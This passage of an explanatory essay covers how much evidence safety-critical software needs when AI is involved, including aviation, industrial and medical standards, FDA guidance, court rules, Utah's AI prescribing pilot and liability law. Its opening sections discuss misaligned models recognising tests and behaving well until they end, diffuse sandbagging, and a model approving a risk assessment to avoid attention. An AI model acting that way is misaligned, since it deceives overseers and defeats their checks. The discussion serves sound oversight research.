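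Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims. They include that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. Another claim, that the company has considered enough ways for things to go wrong, serves as a side-claim. The company acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This is a serious defeater, because a misaligned model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over.

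METR, the research organisation behind the merge study, reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

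A reader can consistently accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. Their agreement therefore depends largely on the first of the claims above, which will become harder to defend as models improve. If Anthropic's methods would have produced a similar report even had the risk been higher, the report is weak evidence of how high the risk is.

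The review had limits. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called its own review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither and METR did not change its conclusions. Examples missing from the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public version could have been more confident in the monitoring than METR was.

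METR (2026) found a similar mismatch in the company's February report on the risk that AI would automate research and development. It agreed that the risk was very low but did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. For the August report, Anthropic gave the reviewers of this topic extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Reviewers would find it hard to reach such a specific disagreement from a finished document alone.

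### Relying on AI-written safety research

As AI does more AI safety research, people will have to decide whether to rely on studies, monitoring tools and safety arguments that a model produced. The usual risk is honest mistakes. Another risk is what the *Risk Report* calls diffuse sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does slightly worse work across many tasks so that no single result looks suspicious.

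How to check a model's research without trusting the model depends on what the research delivers. If the model proposes a theorem, a proof assistant's kernel can check the proof, and people can concentrate on whether the statement matters. If it reports an experiment, somebody else can rerun the code on data the model has not seen. If it builds a detector for deceptive behaviour, researchers can test the detector on a mix of ordinary models and models they have secretly trained to deceive. A subtly bad detector would miss too many of the deceptive ones.

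No such check exists for an argument that the list of dangers is complete, or for a judgement that a laboratory experiment resembles real use. People need to follow the reasoning in these parts themselves and have others look for faults in it, ideally others who would gain from finding one. A second AI system can help look for faults, but its approval should count for little, particularly if both systems come from the same developer and may share errors.

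The *Risk Report* includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Claude's approval would be little evidence of whether it is well-meaning or misaligned, because a well-meaning model might approve because the assessment is sound, and a misaligned one might approve to avoid attention. A specific objection is more useful, because people can investigate it whatever Claude's motives were.

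Tests with planted misbehaviour are probably the best evidence available for AI-written safety tools, but they depend on the planted misbehaviour resembling any that might arise on its own. Anthropic is cautious about this resemblance and concludes only, from its experience with adversarially trained models, that severe hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely" in the models it assessed.

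## How much evidence standards, regulators and liability law require

So far the clinic has decided for itself how much evidence to collect. In aviation, heavy industry and medicine, standards and regulators set a minimum, which rises with the harm a failure could cause. Few of these standards are law. The law usually sets a goal, such as that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system must be extremely improbable, and regulators recognise a standard as one acceptable way to show that a product meets the goal.

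### Five levels of aircraft software

DO-178C, published in 2011, is the main standard for software on civil aircraft. Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?* explains that the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts it as a means of compliance. The European agency, EASA, recognises it in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. Engineers assign the software a level based on the worst effect a fault in it could have.

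| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | Code coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Statement, branch and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Statement and branch |
| C | Major, with discomfort or possible injuries | 62 | 5 | Statement |
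| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | None |

An objective is something the developer has to show, such as that the code complies with its detailed requirements. An independent check is done by someone other than the developer of the item. Level A has only nine more objectives than Level C but requires independent checks for six times as many objectives, so much of Level A's extra assurance comes from having someone else do the checking.

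DO-178C also requires traceability in both directions. The team must link each system requirement to more detailed requirements, to the code that implements them, and to tests and their results. An auditor can then trace a line of code back to the requirement behind it, or a requirement forward to its test. Testers must base their tests on the requirements rather than the code, which helps prevent them from treating an error in the code as the expected result. If the tests leave some code unexecuted, the team must add the missing test or requirement, remove the code, or justify keeping it.

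One rule in DO-178C might catch the clinic's unit error. Developers must report any *derived requirement*, meaning one they add without a higher-level requirement behind it, to the people assessing the safety of the whole system. The clinic never asked for readings in mg/dL, so that assumption would count as a derived requirement and a safety engineer would have to consider it, but only if somebody had written it into the detailed requirements.

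DO-178C relies on evidence about how people built and checked the software, and it assigns the software no failure rate. The limit of one failure in a billion hours applies to what happens to the aircraft.

### When a tool needs its own evidence

A tool may write code or check it, and DO-178C has a simple rule for deciding when the tool itself needs evidence. If a team uses a tool to eliminate, reduce or automate a required step, and nobody verifies the tool's output as the standard would otherwise demand, the team must *qualify* the tool. A companion standard, DO-330, sets out how. The amount of work depends on what the tool could do wrong:

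- A code generator could put an error into the aircraft. For Level A software it needs the strictest of five qualification levels, with evidence comparable to that for Level A software.
- A checking tool could miss an error, and the team may use its result to skip other work too, as when a proof replaces some tests. For Levels A and B this calls for the second-lightest level.
- A checking tool that replaces only the check it performs needs the lightest level.

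A language model that writes flight code is a tool of the first kind. Qualifying it would require showing that it meets its requirements and tracing them through its design, but nobody can trace a requirement to particular numbers inside a neural network. The practical alternative is to verify everything the model writes, which removes the need to qualify the model. Passengers' safety then depends on those checks, and the developer saves effort on writing the code but not on verifying it.

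The same rule applies if a team replaces human code review with an AI reviewer. The lightest qualification level requires evidence that the tool does what the team relies on it to do. The AI reviewers that Shen and colleagues tested accepted more than half of the wrong changes, so they would be a poor basis for dropping a required review.

AI-written proofs are easier to accept because, if a separate program checks them, the team can qualify that program instead of the AI. EASA recognises a supplement, DO-333, that lets teams use formal proofs as evidence for some of the objectives.

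### Failure-rate bands and injury classes

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, uses failure rates. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for a safety function, such as shutting a valve when pressure gets too high.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for a function used at most once a year | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour, for a function used more often |
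|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

Medical devices have their own standards, but the SIL bands give a sense of scale. The clinic's 30,000 error-free runs showed that fewer than one dose in 10,000 is wrong. For a patient taking three doses a day, that limit is 1.25 failures per 100,000 hours, which is slightly too high for SIL 1, the lowest level.

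Even a good test record would not be enough to assign software a safety integrity level (SIL). The failure-rate bands cover the whole safety function, including the sensor and the valve. For the software, IEC 61508 lists development techniques and grades them by level. For example, it recommends formal methods for specifying software at SIL 2 and 3, and highly recommends them at SIL 4. Nobody has shown that a particular set of techniques produces a particular failure rate, so engineers have to use judgement to link the two.

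Medical software follows IEC 62304, which the FDA recognises. The standard requires manufacturers to assume that the software will fail, rather than use failure rates. It classifies software by the harm a failure could cause after accounting for safeguards outside the software. Software is in Class A if it can't lead to unacceptable risk, Class B if it could cause a minor injury, and Class C if it could cause death or serious injury. Manufacturers must document the detailed design of each unit of Class C software, but can omit much of the design work for Class A.

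The insulin routine belongs in Class C. The separate cap of 10 units doesn't change that, because it doesn't prevent underdoses or smaller overdoses. Even for Class C, IEC 62304 doesn't specify a coverage figure or a number of tests. The manufacturer chooses the acceptance criteria and has to defend them.

### What regulators have said about AI-written code

The main software standards predate today's coding models, so none has a rule for AI-written code. The newer documents about AI mostly concern products that contain AI. The clinic's finished routine is ordinary arithmetic that an AI wrote, and it contains no AI itself.

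| Field | Main software standard | Recent work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | DO-178C (2011), an accepted means of compliance | EASA's November 2025 proposal on trustworthy AI, a draft about AI systems used in aviation |
| Vehicles | ISO 26262 (2018), a voluntary standard that carmakers widely demand | ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a specification for AI inside vehicles |
| Medical devices | IEC 62304 (2006, amended 2015), recognised by the FDA | An FDA request for comments on devices that use generative AI |
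| Nuclear plants | IEC 60880 (2006), for the most safety-critical software | A 2024 paper by the British, Canadian and US regulators, with principles for AI systems |

In aviation, the plainest statement comes from engineers, not a regulator: "until the qualification standard is updated, we need a human in the loop". It appears in workshop slides, marked as work in progress, from ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems. The engineers reached this conclusion after asking whether an AI tool can be qualified at all, given that its results are probabilistic and its errors are hard to count.

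For vehicles, the consultancy LHP warns that AI-generated documents and code are not safety evidence by default under ISO 26262. The standard's rule on tools resembles aviation's. A team considers whether a tool could introduce or miss an error, and how likely the rest of the process is to catch that error. A tool needs no qualification if the team would almost certainly catch its errors. LHP advises companies to make this assessment for each use of AI instead of assuming the best case. It reports that assessors already ask who or what produced a document and what evidence shows that it is correct.

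The FDA's position on medical devices is the least settled. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes an approach based on showing a device's competency. This could suit a chatbot that advises patients, but it does not obviously apply to a conventional dose calculator whose code a chatbot wrote. In July, Bilodeau's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026) reported that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI plans uncertain.

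Even where the rules don't mention AI authorship, a manufacturer still has to meet every requirement that would apply if a person had written the code. It is unclear whether meeting those requirements is enough.

### Do rules written for human authors fit?

One view is that the existing rules already fit, because they concern the evidence for the code, regardless of who wrote it. Jama Software describes how successive versions of the aviation software standard moved from prescribing a process towards setting objectives. DO-178C has no objective about how a programmer came up with a line of code. If the line traces to a requirement, survives independent review and passes the required tests, it shouldn't matter whether a person or a model wrote it.

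Skeptics doubt that AI can fit into such a process. *Culture Clashes* (2026), a paper on language models in safety-critical engineering, warns that the models still make errors and that their output may not meet the quality required. In *DO-178C Traceability*, leocamello asks whether a probabilistic system can produce the evidence that a deterministic process requires, since the same prompt can give different results on different days.

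Variation in a model's output seems a weak objection to AI-written code. Once the model has written a routine, the text stays the same and people can test it as often as they like. Two programmers given the same requirement would also write different code. The objection is much stronger against AI checkers, because a checker could reject a routine on one run and accept the same code on the next.

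A better reason for doubt is that the rules rely on the checker having some different knowledge from the developer, as a second engineer usually does. DO-178C treats a check as independent if somebody other than the developer does it, and allows a tool to do the equivalent. If one copy of a model writes the routine and a second copy reviews it under another engineer's name, the arrangement might satisfy the wording, but the two copies are likely to share the assumption about mg/dL.

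The track record behind the rules also comes from human-written code. Aviation's verification, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "quite elementary", consists mainly of code reviews, analysis tools and testing. It has worked extremely well on code written by engineers who had studied the requirements and could report a doubt. Reporting derived requirements, for instance, depends on the author noticing an assumption they have made.

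The checks on finished code should therefore also apply to AI-written code, perhaps with additions. Steps that rely on an author's understanding need a replacement. For the clinic, this could be a table listing the unit and source of every input, approved by someone who knows the meters, and a code review by someone who did not use the same model.

### The FDA's framework for AI models

Sometimes people rely on an AI model's output directly, without any code to inspect. The FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) addresses one such case, in which a model's results support claims about a drug. In DiMe's summary of the draft, credibility means evidence-based trust in a model's performance for a particular use.

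One of the draft's examples is a trial of a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. The company running the trial wants a model to identify participants who don't need to stay in hospital after a dose. The framework has seven steps:

1. State the question. Which participants are at low enough risk to go home?
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model does and what other evidence will inform the decision. In this case the model's output decides alone.
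3. Assess the risk. This combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. Both are high, because a participant wrongly sent home could die.
4. Plan how to establish credibility. The plan describes the model, its training data, the separate data for testing it and the measures of performance.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
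7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

If the model falls short, the company can gather more evidence, add safeguards, change the model or give up the proposed use. It can also reduce the model's influence, for example by having a doctor examine each participant before discharge. This lowers the risk without improving the model, but only if the doctor would catch the model's mistakes.

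The third step is the most useful for the clinic. If patients depended only on the coding model's output for assurance that the routine was right, the model's influence would be total. Tests by a nurse, a proof and a separate guard reduce that influence to hardly anything. But the framework sets no numerical threshold for acceptable performance at any level of risk. Companies propose a standard and the agency judges it.

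Citeline's *Artificial Intelligence* points out that the FDA's January 2025 draft covers only decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. It therefore does not cover a dose calculator. GMP News' *New FDA-Guidance for Industry draft on AI* adds that companies should keep monitoring a model after accepting it. The FDA's official listing still describes the document as a draft, without the force of law. In January 2026 the FDA and its European counterpart issued ten joint principles on AI in drug development, which are also guidance. *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes them as calling for a risk-based approach over a product's whole life.

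In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher (2026) argues that government agencies using a model to draft or analyse regulations should match the amount of review to how serious a mistake would be, and should not use a model where checking its answer takes as much work as finding the answer. For example, it is much harder for a lawyer to check a model's conclusion that a rule fits every relevant court decision than to check that it fits one. Ascher also suggests asking a model the same question several times and taking agreement as reassurance, but a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

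### Reliability in court, reasons for the person affected

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, US federal courts let experts testify only if the side calling them shows that the testimony more likely than not rests on reliable methods reliably applied. The rule doesn't clearly apply when someone presents an AI's output without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) gives the example of a witness who ran a face-recognition program but has no idea how it works. Lawyers can't cross-examine the program to expose a weak conclusion, as they could with an expert.

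The committee's proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. Under the May 2026 revision, the side offering the output would have to show that it helps the jury, rests on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. An expert would normally have to explain how the system produced the result reliably, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

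That exception came out of a dispute over what makes an output trustworthy. Some commenters wanted an expert every time, while others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough. The second group seems right in principle, since a measured error rate on similar cases may be stronger evidence than an expert's account of how the software works. But someone still has to explain why the test cases resemble the case in court.

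Rule 707 is not in force. In May the committee recommended taking no action on it, and in June the committee's parent body agreed, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee planned a small conference for the fall and that the American Bar Association considers the rule redundant. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

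Rule 707 would require only that reliability be "more likely than not", which is a low standard for a dose calculator. The standard is meant for deciding what evidence a jury may hear, which the other side can then challenge.

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation when they are significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. If they ask, the organisation that made the decision must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, including record-keeping that a good explanation may depend on.

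An explanation can satisfy Article 86 even if the decision was wrong. A separate article covers accuracy. Still, an explanation can help people find errors if it includes facts they can check. A rejected borrower who learns that the bank recorded an income of €2,000 a month can show that it was €3,000, just as the nurse could compare the recorded unit with the meter.

EU data protection law goes a little further in requiring faithful explanations. In February 2025 the EU's highest court held that people subject to certain automated decisions are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, so a plausible story generated afterwards would not be enough. Neither this right nor the one in Article 86 would help the clinic much, because Article 86 doesn't extend to medical devices as such, and a patient given the wrong dose gains little from learning the reason later.

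### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot that shows how a regulator can accept an AI system in stages. An app from Nolla Health examines photographs and medical information from adults with mild to moderate acne, then prescribes a topical treatment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the app can prescribe only treatments approved in advance.

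For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week. Accounts differ on the size of the second stage. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) says it covers the first 500 prescriptions, while KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes the company's medical adviser as describing about 500 further patients.

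If physicians found no errors in 500 cases, the 3/n rule would put the error rate below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. The upper limit would be 0.5% after 600 cases, but 3% after the first 100, when the AI starts to prescribe by itself. These figures assume that the count includes errors physicians corrected before a prescription went out, and that later patients resemble those already reviewed.

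A perfect record is unlikely, however. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If they disagreed with 4%, there would be about 20 disagreements in 500 cases, and the upper limit on the rate would be nearly 6%. Many disagreements may only reflect a preference between two reasonable creams, so the pilot needs a definition of an error before errors are counted. Physicians who see the AI's choice first may also agree too easily.

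Five hundred cases are too few to reveal much about rare harm. A serious reaction that affects one patient in 5,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing among them. The last stage is even weaker at catching new problems. If the physician samples 20 cases a week and the AI makes a serious error in 1% of cases, a given week's sample has only about an 18% chance of including such an error.

This may be a sensible amount of evidence for mild acne, because most errors are reversible and patients have weekly check-ins. The same result would be far too weak for insulin, because an error rate of 0.6% across 1,000 patients taking three doses a day would mean 18 wrong doses every day.

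The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) temporarily relaxes certain state rules but disclaims any endorsement of the system. The company must follow its agreed safety protocol and get written approval to change it. KSL reports that the company also sends the state monthly figures on patients and outcomes. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can't waive federal law, and asks whether the system is a medical device that needed FDA review.

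In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board raised concerns about an earlier pilot of this approach, in which the company Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Members of the board helped develop the acne pilot.

### Who answers for a failure

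Regulators ask for evidence before a product reaches people, while liability law determines who pays if it later hurts someone. Utah's agreement connects the two by making Nolla fully responsible for operating the system and barring the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's outputs.

In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software as a product. An injured patient has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was at fault. The manufacturer is liable whether a person or an AI wrote the code. A clinic that develops an app for its own use can count as the manufacturer.

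A court can also presume a defect, for example if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence or the patient shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. Voss, in *The Code You Did Not Write*, infers that failing to review code becomes evidence against the producer. That goes further than the directive, which imposes no general duty to review code. But a manufacturer with no test records will find it harder to rebut a presumption, so evidence collected for the acceptance decision may also matter in court.

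Manufacturers have a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence would probably fail for the unit error, because confusion between mg/dL and mmol/L had already led to a large recall in 2005. It would not matter that the coding model gave no warning. It is less clear whether the model's developer would be liable, since the model is not a component of the finished app.

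Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't claim as a defense that the AI acted autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that the harm wasn't foreseeable or that someone else was partly to blame.

If a California patient sued for negligence over the dose of 2.75 units, the clinic couldn't blame the model, so the case would probably depend on what a reasonable clinic would have checked. A record of a test with 10.0 mmol/L would be much better evidence of care than a signed approval, and the test would have revealed the fault before the patient took the dose.
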